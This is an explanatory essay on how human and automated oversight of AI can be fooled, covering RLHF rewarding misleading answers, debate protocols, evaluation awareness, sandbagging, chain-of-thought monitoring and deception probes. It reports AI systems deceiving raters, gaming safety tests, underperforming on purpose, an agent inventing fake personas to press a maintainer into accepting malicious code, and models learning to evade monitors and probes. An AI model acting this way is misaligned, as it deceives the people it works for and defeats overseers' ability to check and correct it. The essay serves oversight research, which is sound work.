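People who judge an AI's work are sensors too, and training can teach an AI to fool them without anyone planning it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case. Researchers tried to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by having people watch short clips of its attempts and choose the better ones. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge and solved that particular problem.

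### The rater as a sensor

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, explain the method. A rater sees two clips, each a second or two long, and says which is better. A program called a *reward model* learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score:

P(rater prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Here, R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the model assigns to the two clips. If clip 1 scores 2 points more, the rater should choose it about 88% of the time. Meanwhile, the AI practises whatever earns the highest predicted reward. It learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, and about 70 hours of simulated experience. Developers use a similar method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), to train chatbots, with raters comparing written answers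 instead of clips.

The evidence is a clip of what the hand did, which a rater watches and judges with a click. Training rewards whatever behavior gets a favorable click. If hovering in front of the object gets one as reliably as grasping does and is easier to learn, the AI will probably learn to hover, much as the planner in the vault might hang a picture in front of the camera.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time. These random errors don't depend on what the AI does, so they average out over many comparisons. But the robot hand exploited an error that most people would make from that camera angle. Collecting more ratings from the same angle would only have reinforced the reward model's high score for hovering.

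### Approval without accuracy

The robot hand was a single anecdote. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the same thing happens with language models. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. The researchers knew which outputs were correct because people without a time limit had answered the questions and written thorough tests for the programs.

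Wen and colleagues had people judge outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer about a story. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. For the stories, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on ratings of similar answers and one on general chatbot preferences. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests.

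| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs approved, before | After | Best possible likelihood ratio, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Stories, chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 3.4 | 2.1 |

The share of wrong outputs that raters approve is a forging rate. The last two columns assume that raters approved every correct output, so the true ratios were lower. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed.

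After training, the story model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programs became harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test that the raters wrote. The raters spent slightly longer on the programs than before (558 seconds against 540), so they hadn't become lazy.

ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, later reported serious problems in the code. The reward models for the story task never saw the stories, so they could reward an answer for sounding right but could not tell whether it was right. During training, the language model saw only the beginning of each story, which in about 87% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy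 from 49% to 72%. They did this for only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human ratings. With the newer model, the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy even when they cut the stories short again, so the original result seems fragile.

This makes the study weak evidence about competent training. It is better evidence about training in which the judge can't see the relevant facts, which is the case that matters most for overseeing very capable AI. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead of imitated human ratings, the models misled raters far less often.

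### More claims, less checking

Newer models are much better at persuading people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change strangers' views on British policy in text conversations. Elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

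The AI systems won mostly because they said more. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Listeners were barely more likely to feel that a partner had made things up when more of its claims were false (the correlation was 0.05).

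Most of the effect wore off. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about elections but less so about raters, because their verdicts are used in training long before they could change their minds.

Earlier evidence was mixed. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans, though conversations worked better than single messages. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reported experiments with almost 77,000 people, in which the training and prompting methods that made AI more persuasive also made it less accurate. Training that rewards approval may also reduce accuracy.

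Political opinions have no answer key, so these studies can't show whether listeners came to believe more falsehoods. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used questions with right answers, about physics, probability, logic and facts. Psychology students answered 30 of them, then discussed five with an AI adviser told to argue for a particular answer. On the first four, the adviser was always right, always wrong or, in some experiments, right half the time. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. The table shows how often it persuaded the student on the fifth question.

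| Experiment | Students learned the right answer each time | Adviser right so far | Adviser wrong so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | 48% |

In the first two experiments, the last question was one the student had been unsure about. In the third, it was one the student had answered correctly and with great confidence, so every success in the last two rows means that a false argument persuaded the student to abandon that answer. Without the answers, students didn't learn to distrust an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row. The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance.

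At the start, the adviser was a little more persuasive when it was right. Among students who disagreed with it on the first question of the first two experiments, it persuaded 84% when its answer was true and 57% when it was false, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. On the last question of the first experiment, the figures were 76% and 82%, so being persuaded was no evidence that the adviser was right. Students who knew it was often wrong also couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or misleading them on purpose.

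An AI can also invent people who agree with it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in July in which an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. The agent created fake identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Five independent supporters who each provide evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 together provide a ratio of 32, but five personas invented by one agent provide no more evidence than the agent itself.

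AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters against misuse. It can't say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who thinks that talk of AI "going rogue" can hide the human decisions behind such incidents. Her point about blame is fair, but the maintainer would have faced the same fake supporters whoever was responsible.

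### Research that confirms what the AI said

A rater with more time and a search engine should do better than a student in a short chat. Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than the people or the model did alone. The result seemed promising for *scalable oversight*, the attempt to let people supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

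In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) re-examined the transcripts. On questions of general and specialist knowledge, people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages than those who didn't (4.5 on average, against 5.6), and people did best when they didn't talk to the model at all. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people simply answer if they know and otherwise accept what the model says.

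If a person answers the questions she knows and accepts the model's answers to the rest, the pair can outscore either one alone without any real checking. Suppose she knows half the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, which gives her 62.5% alone. If the model is right 70% of the time on every kind of question, the pair will score 50% + 0.5 × 70% = 85%. Yet she accepts every error the model makes on the questions she couldn't answer alone. As the questions get harder, she knows fewer of the answers and the pair's score falls towards the model's.

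The reanalysis doesn't prove that people did this, since they may have talked longer about harder questions. It also can't explain the other task in the 2022 study, about long stories that nobody had time to read in full. In that task, message counts had no significant relationship with accuracy.

In the first of two experiments of their own, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people discuss difficult two-choice questions with an older model, GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, but people with its help were right only 69% of the time. Those who also read AI-written arguments for both answers reached 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

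The second experiment gave people a much better chance. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, the freelancers saw an answer from GPT-4 and knew that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then had about 20 minutes to research it online. Half also got a list of AI-written questions to guide their research.

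The freelancers with the guidance were right 73% of the time, and those without it were right 74% of the time. The experiment took up to 1,700 hours of research, but the freelancers would have done about as well, at 75%, by accepting every answer from GPT-4 without any research.

The research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. One freelancer said there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Finding no objection is good evidence for an answer only if the research would usually turn one up when the answer is wrong. Suppose 20 minutes of research uncovers a problem with 10% of wrong answers and never with right ones. Finding nothing is then only about 1.1 times (1 / 0.9) as likely when the answer is right as when it is wrong, so it should hardly change anyone's mind. The guidance could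 have helped people find more problems, but for the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Most of the freelancers were not experts in these fields, and specialists might do better. *EduPanel* (2026) tested experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They therefore let correct ratings stand about 1.6 times as often as incorrect ones (90% versus 56%). Even when experts noticed an error, they seldom changed their own ratings.

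### Two AIs and a judge

An overseer who can't find the flaw in an AI's argument could ask another AI to look for it. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge decides who won. Training rewards the winner, so each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

Suppose one debater claims that a million numbers add up to a certain total, and the judge has time to check only one of the numbers. The debater splits the list in half and gives a subtotal for each half. If the total is wrong but the subtotals add up to it, at least one subtotal must be wrong, and the opponent picks that half. The debater splits it again. After 20 rounds only one number is left, and the judge checks it.

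Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with little computing power can use debate to settle any problem in *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Reading one side's written proof is enough only for problems in *NP*, whose solutions are quick to check. Researchers believe that NP is a much smaller class.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a more practical example. One AI writes a large program and another attacks it. After a few exchanges, the dispute comes down to which version of a software library is in use. A person can check that without understanding the program.

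### Flaws that neither side can find

The proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the sum, the opponent has to know which subtotal is wrong, and on harder problems it may not be able to find the error. A dishonest debater could present an argument in 1,000 steps, one of which is false, without either side knowing which. The opponent knows the conclusion is wrong but can only challenge a step at random, so it has a 99.9% chance of picking a true one and losing. Beth Barnes described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after it had come up in experiments that weren't designed to produce it.

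The judge can't solve this by rejecting long arguments, because some true conclusions need them. In 2024, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and a colleague avoided the problem by requiring debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. For a large program, debaters would have to document how and why every part works, which would give up much of the efficiency of debate.

The newer protocol gives the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the *prover*, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the *estimator*, only says how likely each one is to be true. Alice must then pick one of Bob's estimates and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. If neither debater can find a flaw, Bob wins.

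In the example with 1,000 steps, Bob can call each step 99.9% likely and still reject the conclusion, because a single false step invalidates it. To refute him, Alice would have to find a step for which 99.9% is clearly wrong, and she doesn't know which step is false either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can always produce estimates that Alice can't distinguish from the truth, using not much more computing power than she does. A dishonest Alice therefore can't win on average by making an argument whose flaws neither of them can find.

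The protocol also makes some honest arguments lose. A correct proof that depends on every one of 1,000 steps looks the same to Bob as one with a hidden flaw. To be sure of winning, Alice needs a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion still holds after small changes in the probabilities of its parts. Code with many overlapping tests might qualify, because no single test is decisive. If a true claim has no stable argument, the protocol rejects it, which is usually safer than accepting a false one. The first version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and a corrected version appeared in July 2026.

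### Where the judge's own errors go

This theory treats human judgment as an *oracle*, a black box that gives a fixed answer to each simple question, and counts that answer as correct. This may be worse than requiring a perfect judge, because if people consistently get a certain kind of question wrong, the theorem guarantees that debate will reach the conclusion that follows from their error.

In the sum example, a debater could use this even against a judge who reads 99.999% of the numbers correctly and misreads only ten. If the dishonest debater can't predict which ten, the debate will almost never end on one of them. But if it knows one of them, it can claim a total that is off by exactly the misread amount and, at each step, put the error in whichever half contains that number. The honest opponent will follow the error down to that number, the judge will misread it, and the dishonest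 debater will win every time.

In a real debate, the opponent could warn the judge about a mistake, which may be the best argument for having an opponent. This works if the warning is more convincing than the mistake. Jones and colleagues found little sign that true arguments are more convincing than false ones, but the students in their study heard only one side.

The guarantees in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) depend explicitly on two error rates that the user has to supply: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. The first is a forging rate. If the AI learns which false claims people tend to pass, a rate measured on ordinary claims will be too low, and the guarantee will be overstated.

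Debate does help people in some experiments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that human judges' accuracy on questions about scientific and technological discoveries rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, though they were still wrong about two times in five. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, in which debate worked best for a given gap in skill between the overseer and the overseen system. All four games worked less often as the overseen system became stronger.

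Much of the favourable evidence also compares debate with a weak baseline, a single adviser who has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so trusting that adviser is no better than tossing a coin. A good model that chooses its own answer may be right 75% of the time or more, and Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which human judges using an oversight method had been more accurate than a frontier model advising in this way. This doesn't rule out debate, because average scores don't measure whether it catches the rare answers that would do great harm, and an overseer may accept lower average accuracy if it does.

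### Making judgment harder to forge

An overseer can easily remove part of the AI's advantage by capping how much it writes. When limited to human length and speed, the AI was no more persuasive than coached debaters. She can also narrow what judges have to decide. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) describes a method for work too hard for anyone to assess as a whole, in which judges decide only whether one specific, falsifiable claim holds. This leaves less room for style to influence them, though someone still has to find the claims that matter.

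Blind review keeps a judge from looking for reasons to agree with the AI, because she researches the question before she sees its answer. Recchia and colleagues point out that this is hard to achieve, since a judge who is asked whether an AI system is safe can guess what the system would say. Randomly assigning each debater a side helps, because the judge can't infer anything from who argues which side and has to listen to the arguments. Hiding an answer's source is not enough by itself. Wen and colleagues' raters didn't know which outputs came from the trained model, and they still approved more of its errors.

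An organisation can also slip answers it knows are wrong into the judges' normal work and count how many they approve. Like the test of the teaching experts, this estimates the forging rate. The estimate will probably be too low, because people choose the planted errors, whereas training favours errors that judges miss.

Later events are in one respect a better test of an AI than human judgment, because no argument can change them. If an AI forecasts next quarter's sales, the overseer can wait for the figures. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, learning the right answers cut the always-wrong adviser's success rate from 48% to 21%. But the record of the event has to be safe from tampering, and waiting slows oversight. For some work, such as AI-written safety research, a clear result may come too late or never.

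A judge can also know something the AI doesn't. Someone who has read the whole story can spot an invented quotation, and a large set of secret tests can catch a program that passes the two or three tests most people would write. Like the watermark in the plant's commands, this works only while the information stays secret. Every rating used for training reveals a little of it, so an AI that never sees the tests can still learn from thousands of verdicts what kind of program passes them. It is therefore worth keeping some judges and tests out of training and using them only to check how many wrong answers the other judges approve.

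## What can a model's behaviour, reasoning and internals show?

An overseer can study a model itself instead of judging its work, by watching what it does in tests, reading the reasoning it writes before it acts, and examining the numbers inside it while it runs. A model has the most control over its behaviour, because it can do whatever it predicts the tester will approve of. It has less control over its reasoning when it needs to write things down to solve the task. It has the least control over its internal numbers, which it doesn't choose directly, though training can change them. This ranking is rough, because reasoning that a model can't do without may be better evidence than a badly trained detector of internal activity.

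### Passing a test the model has spotted

Suppose an acceptable model cheats in 1% of tests, and an unacceptable one cheats in only 7% because it usually recognises them. A clean result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 / 0.93, or about 1.06, so it raises the odds that the model is acceptable by only about 6%. Cheating has a ratio of 0.01 / 0.07, so one instance cuts those odds by a factor of seven. Good conduct is much weaker evidence than cheating because an unacceptable model also behaves well when it recognises a test.

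The 7% comes from a small experiment that *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) calls very tentative. It used a *honeypot*, a test that offers a tempting chance to misbehave. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 cheated on almost none of the other honeypots peralice tried, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system.

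*当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, describes a more controlled experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI. The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the company's leaders valued honesty but that the *grader*, the program that scores answers, rewarded finishing the task even by lying. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers used training documents instead of a prompt because a model might take such statements in a prompt as a sign of a test. They then asked each copy to promise a supervisor not to edit a certain file, although the task required editing it.

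A version from late in the training of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. It followed the grader rather than the leaders. An overseer who saw only the copy that had learned the grader rewarded honesty would have seen it keep the promise 91% of the time. Even if an ideal model always kept the promise, it would be only 1.1 times as likely to do so as this copy (1 / 0.91), so a kept promise would be weak evidence that the overseer was watching an ideal model.

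On a test of ability, a model can't fake the solution to a hard problem unless it cheats, but it can easily fake failure, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Sandbagging could undermine a developer's argument that a model is too weak to be dangerous. Google DeepMind made such an argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro, based partly on tests of stealth and of *situational awareness*, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how two reviewers tried to weigh those test results by asking how much more likely they were if the claim was true than if it was false. The reviewers found the exercise useful, but its outputs were not directly useful.

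The argument is less circular than it looks, since a model needs some stealth to deliberately fail a stealth test without being noticed. But the argument can stop holding as models improve. The reviewers note that developers work to improve some of the same abilities because they make products more useful.

### When failing a test means less

Bad conduct is strong evidence only if the model took the situation seriously. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared agents in safety tests with agents in similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, although they should have done better there if they were simply trying to look good to testers.

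The gap was largest in the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the test's purpose. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose or a false one changed its results substantially, in opposite directions. This may help explain the drop from 34% to 7%, because the line peralice added mentioned both a benchmark and measuring behaviour.

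According to Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, Google DeepMind researchers found that Gemini acted unethically more often when it took an artificial scenario for a puzzle or a hacking competition. In one case, its reasoning treated blackmail as the puzzle's solution.

An acceptable model may fail an obviously artificial test because it is playing along, so failing one is weaker evidence than the factor of seven suggests. The failure still counts for something, because a model that does harm whenever it treats a situation as a game is dangerous if it ever mistakes a real situation for one.

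Incidents that reach real systems are harder to dismiss. In its *system card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which describes how it tested them, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low" and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

### How often models notice

Models are now far more likely to write that they are being tested than they were in early 2025. According to the November 2025 talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya tracked o3 through part of its training. The share of safety tests in which o3 wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%.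 The increase came before any safety training, so it resulted from training for capability.

Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported in June that within a few months Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of their US counterparts. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that dangerous abilities could go undetected before release as a result.

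OpenAI discussed the problem again on December 3, 2026. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that look for misbehaviour, along with the weaknesses of each. According to the summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI's position is that newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may then give the answers testers expect.

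Counting a model's remarks about being tested misses cases where it notices a test but doesn't write that down, so Anthropic also looks inside its models. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored the findings. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the results.

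| Model | Audit transcripts in which test awareness shaped a substantive choice |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed. The objection is fair. If awareness made Mythos 5.2 more careful, the audits were too favourable, and if it made the model treat scenarios as puzzles, they were too harsh. The percentages don't distinguish the two.

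Researchers can test whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by finding a pattern of internal activity that goes with that recognition, suppressing it, and running the test again. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card on such an experiment. Suppressing one pattern moderately increased misaligned behaviour and made the model mention tests less often, while random changes had much smaller effects. The original audit was therefore probably somewhat too favourable. But suppressing one pattern may not remove all of the model's awareness of being tested, so the full effect of that awareness could be larger than the experiment showed.

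METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't be hiding misaligned goals. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, METR rated its agreement as "Uncertain" and named evaluation awareness as its main concern.

### Tests made from real conversations

A model cannot recognise a test that looks exactly like ordinary use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a test that comes close to this. The new model is given the opening of a real conversation with an earlier model, with identifying details removed, and writes what comes next. Nobody has to invent a scenario, and the mix of topics matches real use.

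Agents are harder to test this way because they use tools. If an agent opens a file or sends an email, the test has to supply a realistic response, and an inconsistent one can show the agent that it is being tested.

Realistic tests can also miss rare events. Suppose a model would do something disastrous in one conversation in a million. Replaying 100,000 conversations gives only about a 10% chance of seeing it at least once. Testers can raise the odds by constructing situations that make the behaviour more likely, but those situations tend to look artificial.

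Outside evaluators generally can't get private conversations, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) explored public ones as a substitute. Unless a substitute works well, the most realistic tests will mostly be ones that a company runs on its own models.

### When a model has to think on paper

Most leading models write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, explains why reading this reasoning can help overseers. A language model can do only so many calculation steps in a row before it produces its next word. If a problem needs more steps, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as most people need paper for long multiplication. A model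 planning something complicated may therefore have to write its plan where an overseer can read it.

A model can do an easy task without writing any reasoning, and the reasoning it does write may leave out what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. If we assume that a model never mentions a hint it didn't use, Claude's silence about a hint is evidence that the hint played no part, with a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.75, or about 1.3.

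Emmons and colleagues (2025) tested the other case in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. Models that needed their written reasoning could not easily hide what they were doing without substantial help.

A model's written reasoning can be useful without being a complete record of how the model reached its answer. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* argues that what matters for most practical purposes is whether an overseer can use it to identify things such as impending harm. This seems right, because reasoning that leaves out most of a plan may still reveal enough for the overseer to act.

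A more serious worry is that models may have less need to write out their reasoning. A model that can do ten steps without writing them down today may do a hundred later, and some researchers are working on designs that reason in numbers instead of words. *Loss of Oversight*, which AISI published in May 2026 and based partly on 25 expert interviews, predicts that monitoring that relies on models needing to write out their reasoning will degrade. The experts disagreed about whether designs that reason without words will become dominant.

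Six months later, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) provided some evidence from AISI's tests of leading models before their release. AISI found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than it had anticipated. AISI tests models from several companies, so this is better evidence than one developer's report on its own model. An overseer shouldn't assume that last year's miss rate still holds, though the findings don't mean that monitors have stopped working.

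Cleaner reasoning can also be ambiguous. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared a version of o3 from late in its capabilities training with the released version, using a test that gives the model a reason to falsify a log. Misaligned actions fell from 95.2% of runs to 0.7%, and reasoning about graders or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned to leave thoughts about graders and oversight out of its reasoning. Its written reasoning would look the same in either case, and they were still working on a way to tell the two apart.

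In one study, some words changed meaning during a model's training. The model increasingly used "watchers" and "scoreboard" to refer to whoever might be checking or scoring it outside the test's fictional scenario. Noticing this took extensive reading by hand, so a monitor that searches for words like "test" could miss a lot.

### Asking the model

An overseer can also ask a model what it is trying to do, but the answer is useful only if the model can identify its aims correctly and reports them honestly.

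Experiments can partly answer whether models know about themselves. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model to predict the first from records of what it had done. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did, which suggests that it had some access to itself that an outside observer lacked. It had this advantage on simple tasks but not on more complex ones.

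Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tried a more direct method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He added a concept's activity pattern to a model's internal activity and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best models in the study, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it almost never reported one when he had injected nothing. A "yes" was therefore strong evidence of an injection, but a "no" was only about 1.25 times (1 / 0.8) as likely without an injection as with one.

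Nobody had trained the models in those experiments to hide the injected concept. A model's willingness to answer truthfully is a bigger problem when a true answer might count against it. For example, peralice found that on some tasks Fable 5.2 reported using slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, which hid what its solution was doing. Denials are weak evidence because both honest and dishonest models make them. Admissions are stronger evidence, although models sometimes confess to things they haven't done.

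Developers can try to make admissions more common. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI had a model write a separate report after each answer on whether it had followed its instructions. Training rewarded the report for honesty, and nothing in the report could lower the reward for the answer. But a judge still has to decide whether the report is honest, so training works best for faults the judge can confirm. Many of the experts AISI interviewed thought such methods could become central to oversight with enough effort. They disagreed about whether honesty learned in training would carry over to real use.

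### Where a probe gets its labels

A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, and passes them through its layers. The probes that looked for measurement tampering read these numbers, and so do most detectors of lying. In the simplest kind, a probe computes a weighted sum of n activations:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here, h₁ to hₙ are the activations, and the weights w set how much each one counts. To train the probe, a researcher collects texts, labels each as honest or deceptive, and records the model's activations on them. A program then adjusts the weights and b until deceptive texts score high and honest ones low. The researcher picks a threshold and tests the probe on new texts.

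Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on a model from Meta in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. With the threshold set to raise an alarm on 1% of ordinary conversations, their probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. At those rates, the absence of an alarm would have a likelihood ratio of about 20 to 99 in favour of honesty, which is much stronger evidence than a pass in a test the model recognises. They still considered the performance insufficient as a robust defence.

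The labels are the weak point because they usually come from people's judgements of behaviour. Suppose 100 of 1,000 transcripts are deceptive, but the labellers spot only 60. The other 40 are labelled honest in the training data. A probe that matched every label would look perfect but miss 40% of the deception. It would have learned to predict what the labellers notice, like the human simulator in the diamond vault example.

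Researchers can tell a model to lie so that they know which of its statements are false. But the model's internals may look different when it lies on instruction than when it lies for its own reasons. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field still lacks examples that anyone can confidently label as honest or strategically deceptive. If so, nobody can say how well a probe would detect the kind of deception that overseers worry about most.

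### Hunting for a planted objective

One way to get a reliable label is to plant the problem. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a model a secret aim. They used invented documents to teach it that the reward models used in training overrate certain habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong. They then trained it to exploit these supposed errors and not to admit doing so. Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model.

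Three teams could examine the model's internals and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, and it failed. This suggests that inside access helps, but the evidence is weak. If one team was going to fail regardless of access, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without it. The successful teams could also search training data that included the documents about chocolate. An overseer of a model whose aims had developed by accident might have no such documents to find.

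A later game was harder for the investigators. In December 2025, AISI tried ten methods of detecting sandbagging. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and a second team couldn't reliably identify which ones, even with access to the models' internals. A little extra training on the task brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, which caused false alarms. The two games aren't directly comparable, because the teams planted different things in their models. But the team that prepared AISI's models was trying to beat the investigators, which makes the result more relevant to an AI that forges evidence.

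### Putting activations into words

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect, but newer tools let an overseer ask her own questions. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. An investigator could ask what the activations represent without first collecting examples of the answer.

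A language model asked about another model's activations can write a plausible answer whether or not the activations support it. If it can guess the topic from the visible text, a correct answer doesn't show that it got any information from the activations. Investigators can check for this by planting a fact that appears nowhere in the visible text and asking about it.

Anthropic already uses tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and they are becoming the basis of monitors it runs in everyday operation. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey writes that this translation is proving tractable, whereas a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. The team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This assessment is believable because the people who build the tools have little reason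 to undersell them.

### Can a model forge its internals?

A model can write "I will follow the rules" without meaning it. It can't choose its activations as easily, which is why they come last in the ranking. Forging them is still not impossible. Training changes the weights that produce the activations, and researchers have shown that AI systems can sometimes evade monitors of their reasoning and of their internals.

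If a developer penalises a model during training whenever a probe detects deception, the penalty falls whether the model stops deceiving or deceives in a way the probe doesn't pick up. Nothing in the penalty favours the first outcome. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that training against either the chain of thought or probes may make a model better at avoiding detection. A probe that detects no deception may be good evidence of honesty before such training, but afterwards it may show only that the model has learned not to trigger the probe.

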